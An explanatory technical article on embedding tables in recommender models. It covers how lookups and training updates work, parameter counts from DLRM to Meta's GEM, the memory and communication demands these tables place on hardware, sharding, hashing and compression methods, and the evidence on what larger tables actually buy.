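# Embedding tables in recommender models and what their trillion-parameter counts mean

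## How embedding tables work and why they hold most of the parameters

A recommender model estimates how likely a particular person is to respond to a particular item, for example by clicking an advertisement or watching a video to the end. Internet companies run these models whenever they fill a feed or choose an advertisement, and the models use a lot of computing power. Acun, Murphy and colleagues (2020) reported in *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* that recommenders took more than half of all AI training cycles at Facebook (now Meta).

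Recommenders are among the largest models ever built, as measured by parameters, the numbers a model learns from data. Some have trillions. Nearly all of these parameters are in embedding tables, where each row is a short list of learned numbers for one user, item or other category that the model has to tell apart. The model reads only a few rows for each prediction, so engineers call the tables' contents the sparse parameters. The dense parameters are the weights of the ordinary neural network layers, and the models described here use all of them for every prediction. *PetPS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on serving such models at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, reports that the tables usually hold over 99.9% of the parameters.

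### From an ID to a row of numbers

A recommender model might predict whether a user will click an item. Some of its inputs are quantities, such as the hours since someone posted the item. Others only name something, such as user 40,000, page 9,307, a city or an advertiser. An input that names one of many categories is called a categorical or sparse feature.

A neural network cannot make good use of a raw ID. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so user 80,000's ID would contribute twice as much to the sum as user 40,000's, while users 40,000 and 40,001 would get almost the same prediction. Neither effect reflects anything about the users, whose IDs may follow the order in which they signed up.

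The usual remedy starts with a one-hot vector, a list with one position per category that has a 1 in the given category's position and 0 everywhere else. With four cities, the third becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). No city's vector is larger than another's, and all are equally far apart. But the list is as long as the number of categories, which can be up to tens of millions for a single feature, according to Shi, Mudigere and colleagues (2020) in *Compositional Embeddings Using Complementary Partitions for Memory-Efficient Recommendation Systems*.

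An embedding table turns this long list into a short one. Write S for the set of categories and |S| for their number. The table is a matrix W with |S| rows and D columns, where D, the embedding dimension, is typically somewhere between 16 and 256. If eᵢ is the one-hot vector of category i, its embedding is

x = Wᵀeᵢ

and this product is nothing but row i of W. Suppose the four cities have the rows (0.2, −1.0), (0.7, 0.1), (−0.4, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.3). Multiplying by (0, 0, 1, 0) wipes out every row but the third and leaves (−0.4, 0.9). In practice nobody carries out the multiplication. For ten million categories and D = 100 it would take a billion multiplications, all but a hundred of them by zero. The software goes to row i and copies it, which is why the operation goes by the name of lookup.

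Many features have several values at once, such as the pages a user follows or the last fifty videos they watched. The model then looks up one row for each value and pools the rows, usually by adding or averaging them. In the notation above, a multi-hot vector *a*, with several non-zero entries, replaces the one-hot vector, and Wᵀa is the weighted sum of the chosen rows. The result has D numbers whether the user follows two pages or two hundred, so later layers never need to change shape. A plain sum discards the order in which things happened. Each lookup also adds work, and Acun and colleagues describe an optional cap that Facebook's engineers could set on the number of lookups.

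### The 2019 DLRM, step by step

Facebook published the design of its recommender model, DLRM, with working code in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019). Much of the later literature builds on it. The sizes below are for a version that soon became a standard benchmark, and they come from *Optimizing Deep Learning Recommender Systems' Training On CPU Cluster Architectures* (Kalamkar, Georganas and colleagues, 2020). That version uses advertising click logs from the company Criteo, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features for each advertisement shown.

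The 13 numbers go through a small three-layer network, the bottom network, which outputs a vector of 128 numbers. Each of the 26 categorical features goes to its own embedding table, which also yields a vector of 128 numbers. The model then takes the dot product of every pair of these 27 vectors, multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. That makes 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 dot products. The model joins these to the output of the bottom network, which gives 479 numbers, and passes them through a second, larger network that outputs a single number z. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability of a click.

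The dot products come from an older method, matrix factorization, which gives every user and every item a vector and predicts the user's rating from the dot product of the two. A large positive value means that the vectors point in a similar direction. DLRM applies this to all pairs of features, so it can use the fit between a city and an advertiser as well as the fit between a user and an item. Naumov and colleagues left out combinations of three or more features, which rival designs included, because they argued that these might not justify the extra computation and memory.

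### What a training step changes

Nobody writes the rows by hand. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts the tables together with the network layers, using logs of what people did and did not click. The simplest case, with one user vector u, one item vector v and a predicted probability p that is the sigmoid of their dot product, shows how a row comes to mean something. Let y be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and let η be a small step size. One step of gradient descent on the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes is then

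u ← u + η(y − p)v

When a user clicks an item, the user's row moves towards the item's row, and when the user doesn't click, it moves away. Two users who click the same items gradually get similar rows, even if the logs contain nothing else about them. In a DLRM, the correction first passes back through the top network, then changes the rows in the same way.

A training update changes only the rows that the model has just read. A row that was not used in a prediction had no influence on the error, so its gradient is exactly zero. Kalamkar and colleagues' update procedure therefore goes through the list of looked-up row numbers and changes only those rows. They used batches of 2,048 examples on a single processor. With 26 lookups per example, such a batch can alter at most 2,048 × 26 = 53,248 rows out of some 200 million. The dense parameters, by contrast, all receive a correction at every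 step.

How much training a row gets therefore depends on how often its category appears. *Experimental Analysis of Large-scale Learnable Vector Storage Compression* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports category counts for two public sets of click data, a smaller Criteo set and one from the advertising company Avazu. In both, the most frequent 10% of categories made up more than 95% of all occurrences. In the long tail, more than 80% of categories occurred fewer than five times. The Criteo set has 45.8 million examples with 26 categorical features each, spread over 33.8 million categories, so one pass through the data averages about 35 lookups per category. Most categories get far fewer, while training updates the most popular rows at almost every step.

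Kalamkar and colleagues encountered the same skew when many processor cores updated the tables at once. The cores kept colliding on the same popular rows of the larger Criteo set, which made updates up to ten times slower than when each core had its own range of rows.

A large share of the rows in a big table have barely changed from their random starting values during training, but they still count fully toward the model's parameter total.

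### One count worked in full

The benchmark version of DLRM is a good model for counting parameters because its sizes are public. It is part of MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for AI hardware run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons, the benchmark's Criteo logs record four billion interactions over 24 days.

The model has 26 tables with about 200 million rows between them, and every row has 128 columns. The sparse parameters therefore number

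200,000,000 × 128 = 25.6 billion

At four bytes each, the numbers in the embedding tables fill about 102 gigabytes, close to the 98 gigabytes that Kalamkar and colleagues report. MLCommons gives about 50 gigabytes for the same tables because it stores each number in two bytes. All the other parameters together take roughly 10 megabytes (Desai and Shrivastava, 2022, *The Trade-offs of Model Size in Large Recommendation Models*). That is about 2.5 million numbers, one for every ten thousand in the tables.

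Sources disagree on how many of the 25.6 billion parameters a single prediction uses. A later comparison by MLCommons lists 208 lookups for this first benchmark, an average of eight per table, so a prediction would read 208 × 128 = 26,624 sparse parameters, roughly one in a million. Kalamkar and colleagues, who trained the model when it was new, list one lookup per table, which means 26 rows, or 3,328 parameters, about one in 7.7 million. The lower number is better supported, since NVIDIA, describing the benchmark's 2023 successor, also states that the original used one-hot data and that features with several values arrived only with the replacement.

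The embedding tables store ten thousand times as many parameters as the dense layers, but a prediction with 26 lookups uses some 750 times as many dense parameters as embedding parameters.

### Why the count grows, and who decides

For a model whose tables all have the same embedding dimension D, the number of sparse parameters is

D × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

where k is the number of tables and m₁, m₂ and so on are their row counts. Nothing in the formula refers to how much calculation the model does. Doubling the number of rows doubles the parameters and leaves the work of a single lookup as it was. Doubling D also doubles the parameters, this time without adding a single category.

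In their 2019 paper, Naumov and colleagues tested their model on the smaller Criteo dataset with D = 16 and reported a size of about 540 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues count 33,762,577 categories in that dataset. Storing 16 parameters for each category takes 540.2 million parameters, which matches the model's published size to within rounding.

Shi and colleagues describe recommender models with hundreds to thousands of categorical features. They contrast tables of ten million rows with the dictionaries of language models, which have a few hundred thousand words at most. Engineers can also create new categories by crossing features, which means treating every combination of two values as its own category. Crossing a thousand users with a thousand videos gives a million possible pairs. Xie and colleagues name feature crossing and the number of IDs as main reasons for the size of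 production models.

The designer of an embedding table chooses its number of rows, which need not match the number of categories. Each category can have its own row, or hashing can assign several categories to the same row, so the table can be almost any length. Acun and colleagues report that Facebook's engineers chose the row count separately for each feature, making it small for the towns in a county and much larger for all known plant species. Across three production models, tables ranged from 30 to 20 million rows, with averages between 3.7 and 7.3 million. The most heavily used tables were not always the largest.

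The MLPerf model also has such a setting, which caps each table at 40 million rows. NVIDIA offers versions of DLRM for the same Criteo click logs with 4.2 billion and 22.8 billion parameters, depending on a dataset setting labelled FL.

Published parameter counts rose from 1 billion in a Google model of 2016 to more than 12 trillion in a Meta model of 2022, according to Xie and colleagues. A single table seldom accounts for a count that large. At the usual dimensions, a table for a billion videos has between 16 and 256 billion parameters, so a model needs several such tables, or large crosses, to pass a trillion. MLCommons gave DLRMv3, the third MLPerf recommender, a larger main table with a billion rows and 512 columns, or 512 billion parameters.

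*SparseLift* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent production model for a video platform with about a billion users. The model has hundreds of billions of sparse parameters, well below Meta's total four years earlier, but it also has billions of dense parameters. Kuaishou's dense layers took up a few hundred megabytes in 2023, probably no more than about a hundred million parameters. The Tencent model's tables hold something like a hundred times as many parameters as its dense layers, compared with ten thousand times as many in the first MLPerf benchmark.

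## Memory, bandwidth and communication: what the tables demand of hardware

The tables of the first MLPerf benchmark take up about 102 gigabytes, which is small by industrial standards, but they would not have fit on any one of the GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) that Meta used to train its largest recommenders in the early 2020s. Each of those GPUs had 40 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to the chip. Hardware for large tables has to store them (capacity), read scattered rows from them quickly (bandwidth), and carry those rows to whichever processor needs them (communication). Reducing one of these demands often increases another.

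### Capacity: the budget of a 12-trillion-parameter model

*Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta fitted a production model with 12 trillion parameters onto 16 machines, called ZionEX, using software called Neo. Each machine has eight GPUs with a total of 320 gigabytes of HBM, plus 1.5 terabytes of slower, cheaper CPU memory. The cluster therefore has about 5 terabytes of HBM and 24 terabytes of CPU memory.

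At four bytes per parameter, the model is far too big for this:

12 trillion × 4 bytes = 48 terabytes

Training also needs memory for the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter. A common optimizer, AdaGrad, keeps a running sum of squared gradients for each parameter and takes smaller steps where the sum is large. Storing this extra number for every parameter raises the memory required to 96 terabytes, over three times what the cluster has.

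Meta's engineers saved most of the optimizer's share by keeping one total per row instead of one per parameter. The step size for row i is then

ηᵢ = η / (√vᵢ + ε)

where η is the basic step size, vᵢ is the running total for the row, averaged over its columns, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model's rows have 256 columns, so 12 trillion parameters make about 47 billion rows, and the optimizer's state shrinks from 48 terabytes to about 0.2. Storing each weight in two bytes then halves the tables to 24 terabytes.

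The resulting model barely fits, and only because most of it sits in ordinary memory. HBM has room for about a fifth of it. A few tables with around 10 billion rows each hold nearly all of the parameters. Even at two bytes per parameter, one such table takes 5.1 terabytes, more than the ordinary memory of three machines combined.

### Bandwidth: a lot of reading for very little arithmetic

To look up and pool rows, a GPU reads numbers from memory and adds them together. Each number takes up four bytes and is used in one addition, so the GPU performs a quarter of an arithmetic operation (FLOP) per byte. The eight GPUs in a ZionEX machine can together perform 156 trillion of these operations a second and read 12.4 trillion bytes a second from HBM, or about 12.6 FLOP per byte. Their arithmetic units are therefore busy at most about 2% of the time during lookups, and faster arithmetic would not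 speed up this work without faster memory.

Ardestani, Kim and colleagues, in *Supporting Massive DLRM Inference through Software Defined Memory*, give a simple formula for the bandwidth a model needs:

bytes per second = Q × (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₖdₖ)

Q is the number of predictions per second, pᵢ is the number of rows each prediction reads from table i, and dᵢ is the size of one of those rows in bytes. The bandwidth formula does not include the number of rows in the table, so even a small table can need a lot of bandwidth if each prediction reads hundreds of its rows.

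The memory and bandwidth these recommenders needed grew faster than the hardware. *RecShard* (Sethi, Acun and colleagues, 2022) reports that their memory requirements rose 16-fold between 2017 and 2021, while GPU memory capacity rose less than sixfold. The bandwidth needed for each training example rose almost 30-fold.

### Communication: waiting for rows from other machines

Neo spreads the embedding tables over all the GPUs, gives each GPU its own copy of the dense layers, and divides each batch of training examples among the GPUs. Each GPU therefore has the dense layers it needs for its examples, but most of the embedding rows for those examples are on other GPUs.

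A training step starts with each GPU sending row numbers to the GPUs that hold those rows. Those GPUs look up the rows, pool them and send back the resulting vectors. Once the dense layers have made their predictions, gradients travel the same route in reverse so that the GPUs holding the rows can update them. Engineers call this pattern, in which every GPU exchanges data with every other, an all-to-all. The GPUs also have to combine their gradients for the dense layers. They can do much of that in the background, but the layers that combine features can't start until the looked-up vectors arrive.

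Networks are slow compared with memory. In Mudigere and colleagues' benchmarks, an all-to-all among 128 GPUs ran at 7 gigabytes a second, while a GPU could read rows from its own HBM at 850 to 1,300 gigabytes a second, depending on the GPU model.

The problem has persisted on later hardware. Huang, Li and colleagues report in *FUSEDREC* (2026) that distributed lookups take up to 60% of a training step in Tencent's production models. Requesting a row only once when several examples in a batch need it reduces traffic, but it still leaves many small messages, one set for each feature, and messages of that size reached less than half of the network's peak bandwidth. They grouped features with the same embedding dimension and training settings and sent each group's data together, which raised training throughput by 37.8% on average.

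### Four ways to split the tables

Splitting tables across processors is called sharding. Neo can use a different method for each table.

| Method | What a GPU holds | Where it works well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | Several complete tables | Tables that fit on one GPU | Uneven workloads, since tables differ widely in size |
| Rows | Some rows of a table | Tables too big for one GPU | Extra traffic to combine partial sums, growing with the number of GPUs |
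| Columns | A slice of every row | Large tables with long rows | Duplicate row numbers for every slice, and an optimizer value for each slice |
| Copies | The complete table, as does every other GPU | Small tables | Synchronizing gradients for the entire table |

If a user follows 50 pages and the table of pages is split by rows, the 50 rows may be on 30 different GPUs. Each GPU can add up only the rows it has, so the system must then add up 30 partial sums. If the whole table is on one GPU, that GPU adds up all 50 rows and sends a single vector. If every GPU has a copy of the table, the lookup needs no communication, which is why Neo copies small tables to every GPU, as it does dense layers.

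Neo chooses among these options by estimating how much traffic each would cause and how unevenly it would load the GPUs. One of its placement procedures sorts the pieces by how much work they require, from most to least, and assigns each in turn to the GPU with the least work so far.

How tables are placed across GPUs matters a lot, because all the GPUs wait for the slowest. Mudigere and colleagues show this with a model of 793 billion parameters and thousands of tables. It first ran at under 700,000 examples a second on 128 GPUs, some of which took much longer over their lookups than others. Keeping some tables whole, splitting others by column and copying others across GPUs made it 20% faster. Storing each table value in two bytes added another 20%, but only because the freed memory allowed more choice in where to place tables. Compressing the messages between GPUs added almost 30%, and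 larger batches helped bring the model to 1.5 million examples a second.

The 12-trillion-parameter model ran at up to 1.7 million examples a second on the same 128 GPUs. It was faster than a model one-fifteenth its size because it had only tens of tables and did far less arithmetic per example.

In their abstract, Mudigere and colleagues credit Neo with a 40-fold speedup in training 12-trillion-parameter models, but they measured that speedup on the 793-billion-parameter model. They compared 128 GPUs running at 1.2 million examples a second with an older system of 60 CPU servers, so the result shows the effect of the change in hardware generation more than the effect of sharding. The older system was limited, though, because adding servers to it made the model worse. The 793-billion-parameter model is also the only one for which they show that prediction quality held up on the new machines.

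### Keeping popular rows close

Sethi and colleagues point out that a GPU reads its own HBM at up to about two terabytes a second, but the usual connection to ordinary memory carries only 32 gigabytes a second in each direction. With most of the 12-trillion-parameter model in ordinary memory, training would be very slow if every row were used equally often.

Since a small share of rows gets most of the reads, a cache can hide much of the difference in speed between fast and slow memory. Neo uses HBM as a cache for ordinary memory, and can use ordinary memory as a cache for solid-state disks. When the cache is full, it drops the rows used least recently or least often. NVIDIA's general-purpose software for sharing memory between GPUs and CPUs moves whole pages of memory at a time, and most of that data isn't needed. Neo's cache moves single rows, which made training about 15% faster than with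 NVIDIA's software.

Sethi and colleagues decided on placement before training began. They found that less than 1% of the training data was enough to predict which rows would be popular. Their system, RecShard, put those rows in HBM and left the rest of the same table in ordinary memory. On a production model, the embedding part of training ran more than five times as fast, on average, as it did with existing sharding methods.

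### Persia's 100 trillion parameters

Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested Persia, a training system from Kuaishou and ETH Zurich, at up to 100 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Meta reached.

Persia updates the dense layers synchronously across all GPUs but updates the embedding tables asynchronously. Machines read and write rows without waiting for one another, so a prediction may use a row that lacks the last few updates. This does little harm because two examples processed at the same time seldom need the same rare row. Lian and colleagues measured the effect using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. On four datasets, Persia's AUC was within 0.1 percentage points of that of fully synchronous training. Updating the dense layers asynchronously as well lowered AUC by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

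The largest model in those quality tests was a Kuaishou video recommender with 2 trillion parameters. For the bigger runs, the developers added random IDs to Criteo's click logs and enlarged the table up to 100 trillion parameters, with 128 columns per row. The dense part had 12 million parameters. They report that speed stayed stable as the table grew and that the largest model trained 2.6 times as fast as it did with synchronous training, but they give no AUC for that model.

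The 100-trillion-parameter run tested capacity and speed, and did not produce a useful model. Its random IDs contained no information about who would click on what. The logs were also far too small, with 44 million records for a table of about 780 billion rows. For a single pass to use every row even once, each record would have needed almost 18,000 IDs that appeared in no other record.

It was still a considerable engineering test. The parameters take up 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Lian and colleagues stored them on 30 rented Google machines with 12 terabytes of memory each, and also used 100 smaller CPU machines and 64 GPUs.

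### GEM: when the number of GPUs becomes the problem

Lian and colleagues expected useful models of 100 trillion parameters to arrive soon. Four years later, in *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put the largest of Meta's advertising models at 3.2 trillion parameters, with over 98% of them in the tables. They write that when engineers scale up the rest of the model, the tables usually stay the same size. Training the larger networks takes more GPUs, which makes even unchanged tables harder to manage.

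One model used to measure this had more than 4,000 tables, about 2 terabytes in all, split across all the GPUs. Each GPU has to look up its rows for every GPU's examples, so the results held in its memory grow with the number of GPUs. These results took up less than 4 gigabytes per GPU in a cluster of 256 GPUs and almost 15 in a cluster of about a thousand. In the larger cluster, the all-to-all exchange took over 600 milliseconds, three times as long as the lookups.

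Meta faced the same difficulty with its current large advertising model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta (2025) introduced it as a central model that passes on what it learns to the company's other advertising models. GEM has trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones, and trains on several thousand GPUs. In 2026 Meta described three generations of sharding for its tables.

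Meta first split the tables across all the GPUs. With thousands of GPUs, each held too few pieces for the work to even out, and all-to-all communication slowed as GPUs were added.

Next, Meta divided the GPUs into groups (of 256, for example) and gave each group a complete set of tables. Rows then travelled only within a group, and the workloads were easier to balance. The drawback was higher memory use. Two terabytes of tables take up half a gigabyte per GPU when 4,096 GPUs share one copy, but 8 gigabytes when each of 16 groups has its own.

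Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found a less obvious drawback to working in groups. Each group computes gradients from its own part of the batch and averages its tables with those of the other groups. Gradients from fewer examples are noisier, so their squares are larger on average. The running total vᵢ in the row-wise optimizer therefore grows faster, the steps get smaller, and the model learns less. Dividing vᵢ by a constant fixed this, and training speed then rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to about 4,000.

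In the third generation, each GPU permanently stores only a fraction of its group's share. It collects the rest over the fast links inside its machine just before a lookup and discards it soon afterwards. This keeps the groups small but removes nearly all of the extra memory use.

Meta reports that the tables now add almost no overhead to GEM's training. Once the tables are spread across GPUs, the neural network's intermediate results take up most of each GPU's memory. GEM uses 20–25% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic capacity, double the earlier share, while its training FLOP rose fourfold in twelve months. Much of the remaining waste comes from the dense part of the model, for instance user histories that range from hundreds to tens of thousands of events.

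### Serving live requests

A trained model needs no optimizer state, but it has to return predictions while a user waits for a page to load. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes systems that must sort through thousands of advertisements within milliseconds.

Each request involves one user and many candidate items. The server reads the user's rows once but reads a new set of item rows for every candidate, so the user tables need much less bandwidth than the item tables. They also take up most of the model's memory. In one 140-gigabyte model that Ardestani and colleagues examined at Meta, user tables made up 100 gigabytes.

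Ardestani and colleagues moved such tables to solid-state disks, which cost about a thirtieth as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory. For a model with 143 billion parameters, a cache in ordinary memory handled over 96% of the reads. Each of the cheaper machines answered half as many requests as the machines it replaced but used only 40% as much power, so serving the same traffic took 20% less power. For a model with 450 billion parameters, the same kind of disk was too slow and would have nearly doubled power use. A faster, more expensive kind reduced power use by 5%.

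By late 2025 Meta was serving a model with around a trillion parameters on Instagram. Its tables approach a terabyte, too much for any single GPU, so Meta splits them over several (Meta, 2026). The model has on the order of 100 milliseconds to respond. To meet this limit, it processes the user's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate advertisement. Meta considers scaling up just by adding hardware "economically unsustainable".

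## Hashing and compression: how many of the parameters are needed

Engineers can avoid much of this memory cost by giving a table fewer rows than it has categories. The simplest way is the hashing trick, which divides each ID by the number of rows, m, and uses the remainder as the row number:

row = ID mod m

Ten million IDs with an embedding dimension of 100 need a billion parameters if each ID has its own row. With m = 1,000,000 rows, the table shrinks to 100 million parameters, and ten IDs share each row. For example, IDs 7, 1,000,007 and 2,000,007 all map to row 7, which is called a hash collision. If ID 7 is a cooking video and ID 1,000,007 is a car review, training on their different viewers changes the same row in conflicting ways, and the row represents neither video very well.

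In practice a hash function usually scrambles the IDs first, so chance decides which ones collide. Even a table with more rows than IDs has many collisions. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)*, tested Meta's default hash function on 150 million user IDs and 200 million rows. Nearly 30% of the IDs landed on a row that another ID had already taken. That is what random placement predicts. For n IDs and m rows, the expected share is

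1 − (m/n)(1 − e^(−n/m))

This figure counts only the IDs assigned to a row that was already occupied. If the first ID in each shared row is counted too, about 53% of IDs share a row. With 500 million rows, 13.6% of IDs were still assigned to an occupied row.

### The quotient-remainder trick

Shi and colleagues proposed using the quotient of the division as well as the remainder. In the example above, a second table needs only ten rows, one for each possible quotient. ID 3,000,007 has remainder 7 and quotient 3, so the model reads row 7 of the large table and row 3 of the small one, then multiplies the two vectors position by position. No two IDs have the same pair of rows, and the second table adds only 10 × 100 = 1,000 parameters. (The published pseudocode has a misprint: it reads the large table at the ID's own number instead of at the remainder.)

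Tables of similar length save far more. Two tables of 3,163 rows each are enough to tell ten million IDs apart, with about 633,000 parameters in total. Three tables of 216 rows need only 64,800. In general, k tables for n IDs need about

k × n^(1/k) × D

parameters, where D is the embedding dimension. The only condition is that any two IDs differ in at least one of their rows.

But an ID's vector can be distinct without being learned independently. IDs 7 and 1,000,007 still share row 7 of the large table and differ only in their multipliers. Each ID shares its multiplier with a million unrelated IDs.

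### Other ways to shrink a table

Tensor-train factorization also splits the row number into parts, but each part selects a small matrix. Multiplying these matrices produces the row. This can represent more complicated patterns than multiplying two vectors, though each lookup takes more arithmetic.

Another method uses no embedding table. It puts the ID through many hash functions and feeds the resulting list of numbers to a small neural network, which outputs the embedding. Each ID gets its own pattern of numbers, which is easier for the network to learn from than a single raw ID. Training and serving both take longer, because running the network is slower than reading an embedding from memory.

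ROBE (random offset block embedding) replaces all the tables with one long array of numbers. A hash function picks several starting positions in the array, and the model joins the short chunks found there to form a row. Chunks can overlap, and unrelated features share the same numbers.

Low-precision storage keeps every row but uses fewer bits per number. Going from four bytes to one cuts storage by 75%, so this method alone cannot reach very high compression. During training, rounding to the nearest value can wipe out every small update, so engineers often round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average.

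Pruning sets the least useful values to zero and stores only the rest, along with their positions. Some methods remove the values closest to zero, while others learn during training which values to remove.

### Fourteen methods on the same data

Zhang and colleagues compared 14 methods on the smaller Criteo set, the Avazu set and a commercial advertising dataset from Tencent with 66 million categories. They used an embedding dimension of 16 and trained each method until it stopped improving. The table gives AUC for some of the methods at 1% of the original memory. It also gives training memory as a percentage of the full embedding table's size. The full embedding table itself needs 300% because the optimizer, Adam, stores two extra numbers per parameter.

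| Method | AUC, Criteo | AUC, Tencent | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0.8061 | 0.7583 | 300% |
| Pruning (AutoSrh) | 0.8068 | 0.7215 | 306% |
| Pruning (DeepLight) | 0.8067 | 0.7504 | 306% |
| Merging similar blocks after training | 0.8057 | 0.7420 | 300% |
| Network fed with hashes | 0.8027 | 0.7442 | 3% |
| Tensor-train | 0.8025 | 0.7329 | 3% |
| Quotient-remainder | 0.8016 | 0.7228 | 3% |
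| ROBE | 0.7514 | 0.5828 | 3% |

On Criteo, 99% of the memory was unnecessary. Both pruning methods scored slightly above the full table, perhaps because they removed noise from rows with little training. But in the Tencent results, even the best method lost 0.008, and Zhang and colleagues consider a change of 0.001 considerable in this field. AutoSrh, which did best on Criteo, lost 0.037. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why different methods suited different datasets, so an engineer has to try them out.

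On these two datasets, the most accurate methods also save no memory during training. Pruning and block merging need a full table to start from, as do most methods that learn a different embedding dimension for each feature or category. Low-precision storage shrinks the table but leaves the optimizer's values at full size. These methods reduce the memory needed to serve a model, but a company still needs the hardware to train the original. Pruning can also be slow. DeepLight took almost 28 hours on the Tencent data, compared with under ten minutes for the full table.

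The quotient-remainder and tensor-train methods, hash-fed networks and ROBE use little memory from the start. At 1% of the full table's size, they all lost accuracy on Criteo and on the Tencent data, but on Avazu the hash-fed network had a higher AUC than the full table (0.7586 against 0.7543).

### From 100 gigabytes to 10 megabytes

Desai and Shrivastava report far better results for ROBE. They used it to compress the MLPerf version of DLRM 10,000-fold, from 100 gigabytes of tables to 10 megabytes, "without losing quality". The 25.6 billion sparse parameters became about 2.6 million, roughly as many as the model has in its dense layers.

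This is possible because rows can share chunks as long as each row has its own combination. With chunks of 32 numbers, a row of 128 numbers consists of four chunks, each starting at one of about 2.6 million positions. Two IDs will almost never share all four, even though each stored number replaces 10,000 numbers in the original tables.

"Without losing quality" means that the small model reached the benchmark's target AUC of 0.8025. It needed about 4.5 passes through the data, while the original needed one. But each training step was more than four times as fast, because the small model fits on one GPU and doesn't fetch rows from others, so total training time rose by only 4%. Predictions for 89 million test examples took 97 seconds on one GPU, compared with 203 seconds for the original on eight. At 100,000-fold compression, the model failed to reach the target within 15 passes.

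Desai and Shrivastava also offer a theoretical argument. The later layers mostly take dot products with the embeddings, so a compressed table only has to preserve those approximately. They derive a memory requirement that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows. But their formula also contains the square of the table's largest singular value, a measure of how much the table can stretch a vector, and they assume that this value stays bounded. If rows keep the same average length as a table grows, the square rises at least in proportion to the number of rows and the predicted saving disappears, so the experiment is much better evidence than the theorem.

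ROBE's score of about 0.75 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is also hard to reconcile with Desai and Shrivastava's result. On the same smaller Criteo set, with tables of the same size, Desai and Shrivastava got 0.8048 at 1,000-fold compression, against 0.8031 for the full tables. Zhang and colleagues say that ROBE's randomness makes it slow to converge, and they point out that it mixes all features in one array, whereas most sharing methods keep each feature separate.

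Longer training helps. In Desai and Shrivastava's tests on this dataset, the DLRM needed 1.5 passes to reach its target at 10-fold compression and 2.8 at 1,000-fold. At 10,000-fold it never reached the target, and its AUC ended at 0.8001. But short training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. ROBE trained for more than five hours in the benchmark, six times as long as quotient-remainder, and still scored about 0.75 with half the original memory. Its score hardly changed with memory, which suggests a problem with the implementation or the training settings.

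A company can't necessarily copy the 10,000-fold result. It came from training for 4.5 passes over a fixed log of old clicks, a method poorly suited to the many production models that learn from a continuous stream of new data.

### What more parameters buy

A study from Meta approached the question from the other direction, by making models larger. Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, trained DLRM-style click predictors of many sizes for one pass through the data. They fitted the test loss with the formula

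loss = αx^(−β) + γ

where x is the number of training examples, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. The constant γ is the loss that would remain however much of x a company bought, and β determines how fast the rest shrinks.

For data, β was around 0.1, so ten times as many examples would remove about a fifth of the reducible loss. For computation, it was 0.12 to 0.15, and neither curve had flattened out. For parameters, β ranged from 0.4 to 7.6, and these higher values mean that the gains come quickly but run out early. Even at 0.4, a tenfold increase removes 60% of the reducible loss, so a few such increases leave almost nothing to gain. Ardalani and colleagues found that industrial models were already on the flat part of this curve, whether rows, columns or wider network layers were added. Yet between 2019 and 2021, the parameter counts of Facebook's recommenders grew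 20-fold, while their training data grew only 2.4-fold.

They limit this conclusion to "the model architecture under study", and later designs do behave differently. In *FuXi-α*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2025) agree that older DLRMs gain little from size, but they describe a Huawei model whose predictions kept improving as it grew. This model processes a user's history as a sequence, using attention layers like those of language models.

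### Why firms keep the tables

Even if most of the parameters are redundant, companies go on paying for them, partly because tiny improvements are worth a lot to a company with billions of users. Meta measures its models by normalized entropy, which is the model's loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, write that Meta's advertising teams count an improvement of more than 0.02% as significant.

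Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a very large table can bring such gains. They gave a Meta video-ranking model a user table with 4 billion rows for about 3 billion monthly users, and no two users shared a row. Predictions improved on 14 of 17 tasks and stayed about the same on the other three. The improvement was 0.38% for predicting shares and around 0.1% for several measures of viewing. With 64 columns, a table of this length would have 256 billion parameters, and four such tables would have more than a trillion.

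The method records which ID owns each row. A hash function gives an ID a starting row, and the software searches up to 512 rows from there for one the ID already owns. If there is none, the ID takes the first free row. In the test with 150 million IDs and 200 million rows, searching up to 256 rows eliminated collisions. The live test used ordinary hashing as its baseline, so a good compression method might have done as well with less memory.

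Recent compression results don't settle this either:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Framework for Compressing Embeddings in CTR Prediction*, report a 50-fold memory saving with no loss of accuracy. They first train full embeddings, and their version of Criteo has 1.09 million categories, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 33.8 million, so the two studies' compression ratios are not comparable.
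- Jiang, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Balanced Co-Clustering of Users and Items for Embedding Table Compression*, let users with similar tastes share rows, and do the same for items. They choose the groups before training, which avoids the need for a full table. This cut parameters by more than 75% and lowered recall, the share of relevant items that the model finds, by at most 1.85%.
- Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, compressed the item vectors of a live recommender 12-fold and lost 1.35% of its click-through rate. Their vectors came from a text model, not from a learned table of IDs.

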